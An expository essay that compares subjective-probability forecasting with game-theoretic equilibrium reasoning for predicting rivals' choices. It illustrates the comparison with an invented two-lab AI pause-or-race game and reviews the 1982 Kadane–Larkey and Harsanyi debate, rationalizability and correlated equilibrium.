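# Subjective probabilities and equilibrium reasoning as ways to predict what other actors will do

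## Two ways to predict a rival's choice

Decision analysis and game theory both study choice under uncertainty, and they share much of their mathematics. Decision analysis considers one decision maker who faces an uncertain world, such as a farmer who doesn't know whether it will rain. Game theory considers several decision makers whose results depend on one another's choices, as in chess, wage bargaining, elections and arms races. Both apply when one actor is unsure what another will do, but they predict that choice differently. A decision analyst assigns a probability to the rival's choice, as a meteorologist does with rain. A game theorist derives the choice from what the rival wants and what the rival expects everyone else to do.

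Should a forecaster predict what a rival, an AI lab or a government will do by assessing a probability directly from the evidence, or by reasoning from incentives and mutual expectations? When people have tried the second method, has it predicted better than the first?

According to Aumann and Dreze's *Assessing Strategic Risk* (2005), theorists in the 1950s kept "games against nature" separate from games against an opponent with its own interests, and saw no need to relate the two. Over the following decades, many of them came to treat an opponent's move as one more uncertain event. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), put the acts of other agents in the same category as "chance events, natural disasters and acts of God". Others resisted this view, most directly John Harsanyi in his 1982 reply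 to Kadane and Larkey's *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two AI labs, A and B, must each decide whether to pause work on a more powerful system or race ahead, without first seeing the other's decision. Real labs face versions of this choice. In September 2026, after Anthropic announced temporary changes to its pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across all leading labs and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In each cell of the table, A's result comes first and B's second.

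| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

These invented numbers are utilities, which measure how much a lab wants each result, given everything it cares about. They cannot be compared between labs, so a 4 for A need not be as good as a 4 for B. Only the differences between one lab's own utilities matter.

### The decision analyst's route

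An analyst advising Lab A would draw a tree that starts with A's decision. Each of the two branches leads to a chance node, a point where the outcome is random, with stated probabilities, and no actor in the model chooses it. Here the outcome is B's decision, so the analyst needs one number, the probability p that B pauses.

This p is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly one person believes something. Aumann and Dreze give the usual way to determine it. A person's probability that B pauses is p if they would be equally happy with a ticket that pays a dollar if B pauses or a ticket that pays a dollar with a known probability of p, such as a bet on a roulette wheel. The person's probabilities must be consistent with each other, so someone who puts 0.7 on a pause must put 0.3 on a race, and the person must update them on new evidence.

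The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that B pauses. If A pauses, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 4p. If A races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so its expected utility is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better when 4p exceeds 2 + p, which happens when p is above 2/3. Compared with racing, pausing gains A 1 if B pauses and loses it 2 if B races, so A should pause only if B is more than twice as likely to pause as to race.

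An analyst who starts with p at 0.6 will tell A to race, since racing is worth 2.6 and pausing 2.4. Suppose B then cancels a large order for chips, and the analyst thinks a lab about to pause is three times as likely to do this as a lab about to race. The odds that B will pause rise from 3:2 to 9:2, which raises p to about 0.82, and the analyst now tells A to pause.

This arithmetic needs a starting probability, which the method does not supply. The 0.6 could have come from B's past conduct, the record of other companies in a similar position, an acquaintance on B's staff or a hunch. An analyst could have started at 0.9 without making a logical error.

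Unlike the farmer's rain, B also sees the same table as A and can reason about what A will do. If B maximizes expected utity too, it will pause only if it assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to A pausing. A's p is therefore an estimate of how likely B is to assign that probability, which in turn depends on what B thinks A expects. An analyst can stop this regress at any point by choosing a number, while game theorists try to resolve it by finding beliefs and choices that are consistent with each other.

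### The game theorist's route

*On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2002) quotes a textbook passage in which Roger Myerson describes the difference. A decision analyst first predicts what the other players will do, then solves the client's problem. A game theorist solves all the players' problems together, "like a system of simultaneous equations in several unknowns".

A best response is the choice that gives an actor the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per actor, in which each is a best response to the rest. In the pause game, "both pause" is an equilibrium because a lab that switched to racing would get 3 instead of 4, and "both race" is one because a lab that switched to pausing would get 0 instead of 2. The outcomes where one lab pauses and the other races are not equilibria, because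 either lab would do better by switching to match the other.

There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of an actor's options. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, and some games have only mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so in the only equilibrium each player shows heads or tails with equal probability.

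In the pause game, a lab will randomize between pausing and racing only if both options are equally good for it, which happens exactly when its rival pauses with probability 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each lab therefore pauses with probability 2/3, which is also the decision analyst's threshold. If the labs choose independently, both pause 4/9 of the time, both race 1/9 of the time, and one races alone the other 4/9 of the time. Each lab's average payoff is about 2.67, well below the 4 it would get if both paused.

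A company's board would presumably not make this choice at random. Myerson (1992) reads such an equilibrium as a prediction that each player will act on small private considerations that the model omits and the others cannot see. Another reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Aumann and Brandenburger among others, takes the 2/3 to be each lab's belief about the other, and neither lab randomizes. On that reading, the game theorist's answer is a set of subjective probabilities that makes everyone's beliefs and choices consistent with each other.

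The mixed equilibrium is also fragile. If A's probability that B pauses falls from 2/3 to 0.6, A's best response is to race outright, and at 0.7 it is to pause outright. A similar threshold appears in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In one version of its race model, where each side is either always safe or always unsafe, both "all safe" and "all unsafe" are stable when the maximum risk is between about 0.52 and 0.92, and an unstable mixture separates them. For a forecaster, the 2/3 is more useful as the belief at which a lab's best response switches between racing and pausing than as an estimate of how often labs pause.

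### Why the theory alone does not choose

The pause game has three equilibria, so equilibrium reasoning alone can't predict which one the players will reach. Nash called a game solvable only if combining A's strategy from any equilibrium with B's strategy from any other always produces an equilibrium. The pause game fails this test because one such combination has A pausing while B races, which is not an equilibrium. Two of the examples in Nash's paper also have two pure equilibria and a mixed one, and he labelled both "unsolvable". He added that players in empirical tests of one of them tended toward a particular equilibrium, but this came from observation rather than from his definitions.

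Further principles for choosing between the two outcomes seem to conflict. "Both pause" is better for both labs, which seems a strong reason to expect it. But a lab with no idea what its rival will do, and so with p at 1/2, expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, which seems a reason to expect "both race". Talking beforehand helps less than one might hope. Each lab wants its rival to pause whatever it plans to do itself, so its promise to pause is weak evidence that it will. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports experimental support for the view that agreements are fragile under this condition.

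Myerson accepts that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can make them expect it and therefore play it. Thomas Schelling described this focal-point effect in 1960. Myerson treats what draws their attention as a cultural or psychological question, such as whether the players see one another as comrades or as rivals. A forecaster who agrees has to look beyond the payoff table and judge evidence about the particular people involved, as the decision analyst does from the start.

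Rationality alone doesn't ensure that the labs will reach even *some* equilibrium. Suppose A expects B to pause, and B expects A to race. Each chooses its best response to what it expects, so A pauses, B races, and the outcome is one of the mismatched cells. To rule this out, each lab must correctly predict what the other will do. To support that assumption, game theorists have often appealed to common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. *Notes for class #5* (Nau, 2008) lists what would need to be common knowledge among the players: one another's utilities, the kind of equilibrium to look for and, where there are several, a way to settle on the same one.

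Myerson defends part of this by arguing that analysts should not think themselves cleverer than the people they study. If the analyst's model is right, intelligent players also know it, and know that the others know it. This argument covers the payoffs but not which equilibrium the players have in mind. Even for the payoffs, it is an idealization. Gmytrasiewicz reports Halpern and Moses's result that actors who communicate over channels that can lose messages never reach common knowledge in finite time unless they assume more than they know.

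People who build such models often say this themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses two states that choose between racing toward superintelligence and a moratorium. In one region of the model, called Trust, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race but each fears pausing alone, as in the two-lab game. The paper notes that its framework identifies stable outcomes and does not predict which strategy the other player will adopt. Robert Aumann made the broader claim that solution concepts in general "are indicators, not predictions" (quoted by Nau).

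### Advising, forecasting and changing the rules

Part of the quarrel between the two schools comes from running together three jobs that need different things.

Lab A's adviser works for one actor and needs a single probability. A rough estimate will often do, because it only matters which side of 2/3 the probability falls on. But it is hard to measure, because the dollar ticket that defines p can change the game when the bet is on a rival, whereas a bet on the weather doesn't affect the weather. Aumann and Dreze give an example in which two players each get 1 if both choose the first of two options, 7 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. One would expect both to choose the second. If each player also has a side bet that pays 8 when the other chooses the first, the equilibria stay the same, but both players now get 9 when both choose the first, and the game has the same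 structure as the pause game. The second option is no longer the obvious forecast, and Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection switches to the first. Aumann and Dreze avoid this problem by deriving the probabilities from preferences among the strategies a player really has, together with lotteries over outcomes. Their theorem shows that an adviser can coherently hold a p for a rival's move, but it doesn't determine the value of p.

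An outside forecaster predicts what all the actors will do without being one of them. The forecaster can bet on B without affecting either lab's payoffs, but needs a probability for each of the table's four cells, which can't be worked out from a separate probability for each lab. Suppose each lab has a 0.7 chance of pausing. If they decide independently, both pause with probability 0.49 and only one pauses with probability 0.42. If both react to the same news in the same way, both pause with probability 0.7 and they never mismatch. Equilibrium reasoning considers how the labs' choices depend on each other, so one might expect it to help more here than with the adviser's single number.

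A policy analyst has to predict what would change under a new rule, and a record of past conduct can mislead. Myerson gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the winner used to pay its own bid and will now pay the second-highest. The bidder still sits at the same typewriter and fills in much the same sheet of paper, so a theory based on surroundings and experience would predict almost no change in behaviour. To predict the new bids, the analyst has to consider what the bidders stand to gain.

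Suppose a government fines any lab that races, and the fine costs the lab 1 unit of utility. Racing alone now brings 2 and racing together brings 1. The threshold for pausing drops from 2/3 to 1/3, so pausing is the best response to a much wider range of beliefs. The probability of pausing in the mixed equilibrium also drops to 1/3, so anyone who treated it as a forecast would conclude that fining labs for racing makes them pause less often. "Both race" is still an equilibrium too, and two labs that firmly expect each other to race will pay the fine and race. If the fine is above 2, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The analyst can then predict that both labs will pause without knowing what either lab expects, provided the payoffs are right and the labs act on them.

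## The exchange between Kadane and Larkey and Harsanyi

In 1982 the journal *Management Science* published a thirteen-page argument about how a player should form beliefs about an opponent. Joseph Kadane, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleague Patrick Larkey opened it with *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. Harsanyi wrote a comment, Kadane and Larkey replied in less than a page, and Harsanyi closed with a short rejoinder.

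Both sides were Bayesians, who represented beliefs as probabilities and updated them on evidence. Harsanyi himself had brought such probabilities into game theory, in three papers from 1967 and 1968 that later earned him a Nobel Prize. The papers dealt with games in which the players don't know one another's payoffs or options. As Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) explain in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, each player in such a game needs probabilities for what the rival wants, for what the rival thinks the player wants, and so on without end. Harsanyi gave each player a "type", which contains everything that player privately knows, and assumed that all players start from one shared probability distribution over types. A player then has subjective probabilities for which type of rival it faces, but an equilibrium still determines what each type does.

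Kadane and Larkey thought a player could put a probability on that too. So did the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who argued from a "puristic Bayesian position" in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982). He thought Harsanyi's version of Bayesian game theory was still closer in spirit to game theory than to decision theory.

### One probability is enough

Kadane and Larkey advised a player to maximize expected utility given its own beliefs about what the others will do. They granted that a thorough Bayesian also has opinions about what the opponent believes and what the opponent believes the player believes. They added that such a person also has opinions about the phase of the moon. In a game played once, only the opinion about the opponent's behaviour enters the calculation, and the player can average out the rest.

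In the pause game, suppose Lab A thinks there is a 0.7 chance that B expects A to pause. A thinks B will pause with probability 0.9 if B expects this, and with probability 0.2 if not. A's probability that B pauses is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, just above the threshold of 2/3, so A should pause. A would make the same choice if it had reached 0.69 by studying B's past conduct, without considering B's expectations.

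But the averaging lets A ignore what B expects only once A has a probability that B pauses, and reasoning about what B expects may still be the best way to arrive at that probability. If A lowers its probability that B expects a pause from 0.7 to 0.6, its probability that B pauses falls to 0.62, and A should race.

According to Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, Kadane and Larkey wanted economists to treat the source of prior beliefs as an empirical question and to draw on fields such as cognitive psychology to answer it. The philosopher Isaac Levi explains the reasoning in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998). Bayesian rationality includes no rule for judging what others will choose. Whether the other players are rational, whether they think the player is rational, and what they want are all questions of fact.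 A player should use all the evidence on how the others have behaved, and rational players who do so may not reach a Nash equilibrium.

This left little need for solution concepts, which are rules, such as Nash equilibrium, that game theorists use to pick out certain outcomes as the solutions of a game. A player could use one to set a probability but didn't have to. Kadane and Larkey also thought that the search for solution concepts had blurred the difference between normative claims, about how people ought to play, and positive claims, about how they do play.

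This difference matters in matching pennies, for example, where both players show heads half the time in equilibrium. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match has good evidence that the other shows heads 60% of the time. The equilibrium is then a wrong description of the opponent and poor advice for the player, who would win 60% of the rounds by always showing heads but only half by following the equilibrium.

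### Which differences between games matter

Game theorists usually separate zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, from variable-sum games, in which both can gain or lose together. They have good reason to, because in a two-person zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does. For example, a player who shows heads half the time in matching pennies always breaks even on average. Equilibrium strategies in variable-sum games often lack this guarantee. A lab that pauses with probability 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium of the pause game, averages about 2.67 if its rival does the same but only 0.67 if its rival races.

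For Kadane and Larkey, the distinction between zero-sum and non-zero-sum games loses most of its importance because the player makes the same calculation in both. For each option, it multiplies its own utilities by its probabilities for the opponent's choices and adds the results, then picks the option with the highest total. The opponent's payoffs matter only as evidence about what the opponent will do. Knowing that the opponent wants the opposite outcome helps the player estimate those probabilities but doesn't require a separate theory. The number of players also matters less, since a player with five rivals assigns a probability to each combination of their choices and then makes the same calculation.

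A player who acts on a forecast in a zero-sum game gives up the equilibrium strategy's guarantee, which protects against bad forecasts. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads because he expects the opponent to show heads 60% of the time will lose 60% of the rounds if the opponent shows heads only 40% of the time. Spohn, too, aimed his objections at two-person zero-sum games, which looked like the most settled part of the theory and are where a game theorist can best answer that the equilibrium strategy needs no forecast.

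Repetition, by contrast, matters more on the subjective view. In a single play, A's choice cannot influence B's. If the labs will meet again, A has to consider how its choice now will affect what B does next, so A's opinions about how B learns and what B expects also affect its choice. With a probability of 0.6 that B will pause, A should race in a single play. Now suppose there are two rounds, and A thinks B will pause in the second with probability 0.9 if A paused in the first and 0.2 if A raced, whatever B did in the first. Pausing first is worth 2.4 now and 3.6 later, for a total of 6. Racing first is worth 2.6 now and 2.2 later, for a total of 4.8. A should now pause first, even though its belief about B's first move hasn't changed. Repeated play also gives A a record from which to correct a bad starting probability.

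### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi's *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* takes a different view of game theory's purpose. In this view, the theory's solution concepts are meant to define precisely what it means to act rationally when all the players expect one another to act rationally. Harsanyi argued that a player who ignores these concepts is "throwing away essential information", namely that the other players are rational and expect rationality in return.

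He also complained that Kadane and Larkey had deprived game theory of its most interesting problem. They told a player to maximize expected utility, he wrote, "without giving him the slightest hint of how to choose these subjective probabilities" rationally. Game theorists had spent decades on how to derive a definite prediction from the assumption that players expect each other to be rational, and Kadane and Larkey proposed to take that prediction as given.

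This complaint is a serious one, and some people who share Kadane and Larkey's interest in psychology accept it. Larrouy and Lecouteux quote Michael Bacharach and Susan Hurley, who wrote in 1991 that in many games the rational choice follows trivially once the theorist has specified the players' prior beliefs. A theory of games therefore has to explain the priors. Larrouy and Lecouteux's own explanation is that a player imagines having the other's goals and beliefs, works out what it would do, and expects the other to do that. They note that this fails when the other reasons differently. In the pause game, an A that maximizes expected utility might put itself in B's place, conclude that it would pause, and expect B to pause. But if B always guards against the worst case, it will race, because racing never brings less than 2 and pausing can bring 0.

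Harsanyi also made a weaker claim, that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality from each other. Used this way, equilibrium analysis is a rough aid to judgment that a forecaster can adjust or abandon. This use is compatible with Kadane and Larkey's position, provided that the forecaster checks whether the aid works.

### What each side conceded

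In their reply, Kadane and Larkey said more about where probabilities should come from. They asked for an empirically supported psychological theory that would predict, at least probabilistically, which strategies people will use, given the game and their psychological makeup. Smith and von Winterfeldt point out that this paraphrases Harsanyi, who had said that a player would need such a theory against opponents who were "actually or potentially irrational". Kadane and Larkey answered that this describes most opponents.

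Harsanyi had conceded that equilibrium analysis isn't enough against some rivals, and he had defended the assumption of mutual rationality only where it is realistic. Kadane and Larkey had in effect conceded that the advice to maximize expected utility is incomplete, since using it also requires a theory of how opponents behave. The remaining disagreement was largely about how many real opponents are close enough to rational for the equilibrium to be a good guide, which neither side could settle by argument. They also still disagreed philosophically, because Harsanyi wanted a standard for which beliefs a rational player *should* hold, and Kadane and Larkey denied that rationality provides one.

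The dispute is hard to resolve because, as the economist Robert Sugden (1991) later wrote, game theory requires a rational player to treat the opponent's acts as if they were states of nature, like the weather, while also recognizing that the opponent is rational. Kadane and Larkey treated the opponent's acts as states of nature, while Harsanyi reasoned from the opponent's rationality.

### The argument in 1983

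Several short notes in *Management Science* took up the dispute the next year. James Kahan of the RAND Corporation, in *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983), called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but warned managers that the differences between them were substantive. Roth and Schoumaker (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, cited empirical results. Experiments are directly relevant to the dispute because they can show whether players choose as a solution concept predicts and whether they expect others to.

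Rothkopf's *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* (1983) looked for a middle course, with particular attention to bidding. It described two models in which competitors respond partly to a rational analysis of their situation and partly to other things. The pause game can illustrate the idea. Suppose a government fines racing by 3 units of utility, enough to make pausing better whatever the rival does. An analyst thinks there is a 0.9 chance that B will act on these payoffs and pause. If B doesn't, perhaps because its managers have staked their careers on a launch date, the analyst thinks it will race with probability 0.8. The probability that B races is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. If the evidence about B leaves the analyst only 50% sure that it will act on the payoffs, the probability rises to 0.4.

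Kadane worked with Morris DeGroot on what two Bayesians need to know to play a game in which they take turns. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Equilibrium, Common Knowledge, and Optimal Sequential Decisions*, recall the 1983 result that the two players' optimal strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium. Like the mismatched labs in the pause game, this result supports Kadane and Larkey on a point of logic, but it doesn't show how often real players have mismatched beliefs.

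Kadane and Larkey's second joint paper, *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), was harsher than the first. Smith and von Winterfeldt quote its judgement that more than thirty years of game theory had been "cumulatively useless", both for telling people how to behave in conflicts and for predicting how they do behave. Kadane and Larkey blamed the lasting confusion of the two aims partly on poor methods of checking models against behaviour. This is plausible, because a theory that switches between advice and prediction is very hard to refute. If people don't play the equilibrium, a theorist can say that they played badly and that the theory only tells them how they should play. If someone then asks why a client should follow it, the theorist can answer that rational opponents play this way.

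Martin Shubik, another prominent game theorist, accepted that these were good questions but rejected the remedy. In his 1983 comment on the paper, he wrote that replacing a game among several people with several one-person problems, each with a black box that updates probabilities, "solves no problems, it slurs over them". His point applies most strongly to an outside forecaster. Lab A's adviser only needs to assign a probability to what B will do, but a forecaster who has to predict both labs is left with two black boxes and no account of what each lab will assume about the other.

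By 1987 Shubik had become more modest about applications. In a lecture that Smith and von Winterfeldt describe, he divided game theory into a "high-church" version concerned with formal mathematics, a "low-church" version that applies basic concepts to specific problems, and a "conversational" version consisting of advice on how to think strategically. He thought the low-church work had been of some, but relatively little, value and the conversational kind had been of a good deal, though it would hardly exist without the mathematics. His assessment supports using game theory to educate forecasters much more strongly than using it to produce forecasts.

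### Advice to one side

Howard Raiffa, who began in game theory and became a founder of decision analysis, offered the most usable version of Kadane and Larkey's programme. In a 1982 book on negotiation, he objected that game theory deals with how brilliant, all-knowing people should behave and is of little use to someone facing a messy problem. He proposed an asymmetric approach in which the analyst *prescribes* what the client should do and *describes* what the other side is likely to do, without assuming that the other side is rational.

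Suppose a client and a supplier can gain 100 between them if they agree on how to divide it, and the client will make one final offer. If the supplier cares only about money, it should accept anything above zero, so the client should offer 1 and keep 99. An analyst who has studied similar suppliers might instead find that they accept an offer of 1 one time in ten, an offer of 20 half the time and an offer of 40 nine times in ten. The client can then expect to keep about 10 on average by offering 1, 40 by offering 20 and 54 by offering 40. Of the three, 40 is clearly the best offer. (I.e. the client's choice is a best response to a description, and the numbers here are invented.)

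A supplier who refuses 20 may well be rational and care about fairness or its reputation, as Harsanyi's defenders could argue. But the analyst would learn about those concerns mainly from how suppliers behave, which is the evidence Raiffa wanted to use.

A more serious difficulty is that the other side can hire an analyst too. If the supplier learns that the client offers 40 because suppliers so often refuse 20, it has a reason to start refusing 40. The acceptance rates then change because the client relied on them. Relying on past behaviour is safest when the other side doesn't know about it or can't adapt in time. Adversarial risk analysis, which builds on Kadane, Larkey and Raiffa, tries to address this problem by simulating the rival's decision.

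Decision analysts mostly took Raiffa's side. Sebenius's *Negotiation Analysis* (1992) starts from the premise that advice to one party need not presume full game-theoretic rationality in the other, and Smith and von Winterfeldt thought in 2004 that most researchers in decision analysis had come to prefer this approach. Both were decision analysts and editors at the journal, so they knew the field well but were also describing their own camp. They report a preference among people who give advice, which is some evidence that the approach is practical but little evidence that it predicts better. Raiffa himself didn't discard game theory. According to a reviewer in Times Higher Education, a later book of his on negotiation gives much of its space to partisan advice for a single decision maker and also surveys game theory.

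### Can a coherent belief about a rival be absurd?

Harsanyi's complaint suggests testing whether a player can believe anything at all about a rival if the player's probabilities only have to be consistent with each other.

An analyst could put 0.95 on racing and 0.05 on pausing for the lab that faces a fine of 3, even though pausing is better for that lab whatever its rival does. The two numbers add up to 1, so no rule of probability forbids them. New evidence would correct them, but slowly. If the analyst sees three independent signs of a pause, each three times as likely from a lab about to pause as from one about to race, the probability of a pause rises from 0.05 to about 0.59. A one-time crisis may not leave time for three signs, and an analyst who started with a probability of exactly zero would never raise it, whatever the evidence.

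So coherence permits beliefs that most people would call absurd, but it permits fewer of them once the analyst has to give probabilities for more than the final choice. Suppose the same analyst is 90% sure that the lab has these payoffs and will act on them. The lab can then race only in the remaining 10% of cases, so the probability of a race can be at most 0.1, and an analyst who says 0.95 has contradicted themselves. Kadane and Larkey's framework therefore retains Harsanyi's information, because anyone who really has it must use it to be coherent.

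How much knowing that B is rational helps A predict B's choice depends on the game. Without the fine, either choice can be rational for B, so even if A is certain that B is rational, A can assign any probability between 0 and 1 to either choice. Some critics concluded that once game theorists allow players any coherent beliefs, "anything can happen", a worry that Hédoin (2016) discusses in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*. In 1987, Aumann tried to reconcile the two camps by also assuming that the players' beliefs come from a common prior.

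### Is the rival's rationality evidence?

Harsanyi called the players' rationality "information", but someone has to find out whether the players are rational. A chess player who learns that the opponent is a grandmaster has evidence about how well the opponent will play. An analyst who writes down a foreign government's payoffs and calls the government rational is assuming both things, and if the government makes a surprising choice, either assumption could be wrong. Kadane and Larkey seem to me to have the stronger argument on this point, and Harsanyi comes close to conceding it when he restricts himself to cases where the assumption of rationality is realistic.

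Assuming mutual rationality also requires evidence about what each actor thinks of the other, which is easy to overlook. Suppose B is perfectly rational and has exactly the payoffs in the table, but doubts A's board and assigns a probability of only 0.6 to A pausing. B will then race. A could know everything about B's competence and goals and still get this wrong because it lacked evidence about B's opinion of A. If A's board is new, B's past choices might not reveal that opinion either.

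Harsanyi's weaker claim is that equilibrium analysis helps people form reasonable expectations even about imperfect rivals. This could be true even if people aren't perfectly rational, because a theory with false assumptions may still predict better than an unaided guess. The way to test it is to see whether forecasters who use the analysis do better than those who don't. Kadane and Larkey's psychological theory has to be tested the same way, since the fact that real people fall short of perfect rationality isn't enough to show that their theory predicts better.

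## What follows from assuming that rivals are rational

Harsanyi described the rationality of one's rivals as information. Between 1984 and 1995, several theorists worked out how much a forecaster can learn from it. They specified what the players believe about each other and proved which choices, or which probabilities for those choices, remain possible. Stronger assumptions about the players' beliefs give narrower forecasts but hold for fewer real groups of players.

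### Certainty that everyone is rational

In these theorems, a player is rational if its choice is a best response to its beliefs, however odd those beliefs are. Players have common belief in rationality if all of them are certain that everyone is rational, all are certain that everyone is certain of this, and so on without end.

In 1984 Bernheim and Pearce independently proposed a way to work out what such players might do. The analyst first removes every option that isn't a best response to any belief about what the rivals will do. Some of the remaining options may have made sense only as responses to the ones just removed, so the analyst removes those responses too, and repeats this until no more can be removed. The options that remain are called rationalizable.

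For example, suppose Lab A's government fines it 3 units of utility for racing, while Lab B, in another country, faces no fine. Racing now brings A 0 if B pauses and −1 if B races, while pausing still brings it 4 and 0 respectively. Pausing is better for A whatever B does, so the first round removes racing for A. Racing survives that round for B, because it is B's best response if A races. In the second round, B can no longer expect A to race. If A pauses, B gets 4 from pausing and 3 from racing, so B will pause too. A forecaster can therefore predict that both labs will pause, even though only A faces a fine.

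This prediction requires B to know about the fine and expect A to act on it. B doesn't have to be certain that A will pause, since pausing is B's best response whenever it thinks A is at least 2/3 likely to pause.

*The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* (Tan and Werlang, 1988) proved that each further round of removing options needs one more layer of belief. A rational player avoids the options removed in the first round, a rational player who is also certain that the others are rational avoids those removed in the second, and so on. The proof is by induction. If a rational player is certain that its rivals will choose only from the options left after some round, its own choice must be a best response to a belief about those options, so that choice survives the next round.

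Tan and Werlang also proved the converse, that for every choice surviving all the rounds, some beliefs consistent with common belief in rationality would lead a player to make it. A forecaster who assumes only common belief in rationality therefore has no grounds for ruling out any of these choices.

In the original pause game, where neither lab faces a fine, either choice can be rational, so the procedure removes nothing and all four cells of the table remain possible. In one of Bernheim's games, the procedure also removes nothing, even though there is only one Nash equilibrium.

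| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The game's only equilibrium is middle and centre. The row player will choose top if she expects right, and the column player will choose right if he expects bottom. She will choose bottom if she expects left, and he will choose left if he expects top. These expectations form a cycle, so all nine cells are rationalizable. Players end up in the corners when each thinks they have outguessed the other.

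### Adding a common prior

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) also assumed a common prior to get a narrower forecast. Under this assumption, the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. Before learning anything private, they would all have given the same probabilities to everything, including what each of them would eventually choose.

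Aumann proved that if the players have a common prior and their rationality is common knowledge, the probabilities of their joint choices form a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint choices under which no player who is told only their own part would gain by doing something else. He illustrated it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

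| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a referee picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only his own move. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. If he obeys, he gets 6 or 2, an average of 4. If he goes straight instead, he gets 7 or 0, an average of 3.5, so he should obey. A driver who hears "go straight" knows that the other will swerve, so he gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving.

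Under this arrangement, the drivers never crash and their payoffs average 5 each. In the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver independently swerves with probability 2/3, so they average about 4.67 and crash one time in nine.

In Aumann's theorem, whatever private information leads a player to its choice takes the place of a referee's instruction, so the theorem requires no referee or deliberate randomizing. The proof takes fewer than a dozen lines. Given any piece of information, a rational player's choice is at least as good as the alternatives. If several pieces of information lead to the same choice, that choice is also at least as good on average across them. A player told only which choice to make therefore has no reason to change it, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. With a common prior, a single probability distribution meets this condition for all the players.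 Aumann also showed that rational players with suitable private information could produce any correlated equilibrium.

The theorem can rule out some forecasts of the pause game. In both forecasts below, each lab has a 0.7 probability of pausing.

| | Both pause | Only A pauses | Only B pauses | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent choices** | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| **Related choices** | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

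If the choices are independent, a lab that races still assigns a 0.7 probability to its rival pausing. This is above the threshold of 2/3, so the lab should have paused, and the forecast contradicts the assumption that the lab is rational. If the choices are related as in the second row, a lab that pauses assigns a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, to its rival pausing, and a lab that races assigns 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The first probability is above the threshold and the second is below it, so each lab is making its best response and the second forecast is a correlated equilibrium.

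The same conditions limit the total probability of a mismatch, where one lab pauses and the other races, to 4/9. With common belief in rationality alone, a forecaster could consider a mismatch certain. But the limit applies only to a forecaster who shares the labs' prior and knows only what is common knowledge between them. It also doesn't help predict whether both labs will pause, which is probably the most important question, because the probability of that can still be anything from 0 to 1.

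Players' choices can be correlated without collusion. Aumann gives the example of two players who went to the same business school and a third who doesn't know what the school teaches. The third player may expect the other two to act alike without being able to guess what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which such a belief changes a player's best choice. Charles has one option that pays 3 if Ann goes up, another that pays 3 if she goes down, and a third that pays 2 if Ann goes up and Bob left, or Ann down and Bob right. If Charles thinks Ann and Bob choose independently, the third option is never his best. If he is sure that one of those two pairs of moves will occur and thinks them equally likely, the third option is worth 2 on average and the others 1.5 each. A government responding to several labs is in a similar position, and it has good reason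 to expect people with similar training and the same news to make related choices.

### When the players disagree from the start

Aumann used a zero-sum game to show what happens without a common prior. The numbers below are the row player's gains, which are also the column player's losses.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

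The row player can guarantee herself at least 1 by choosing top, and the column player can limit his loss to 1 by choosing left. Most game theorists would expect rational players to make these choices, which are also the game's only correlated equilibrium.

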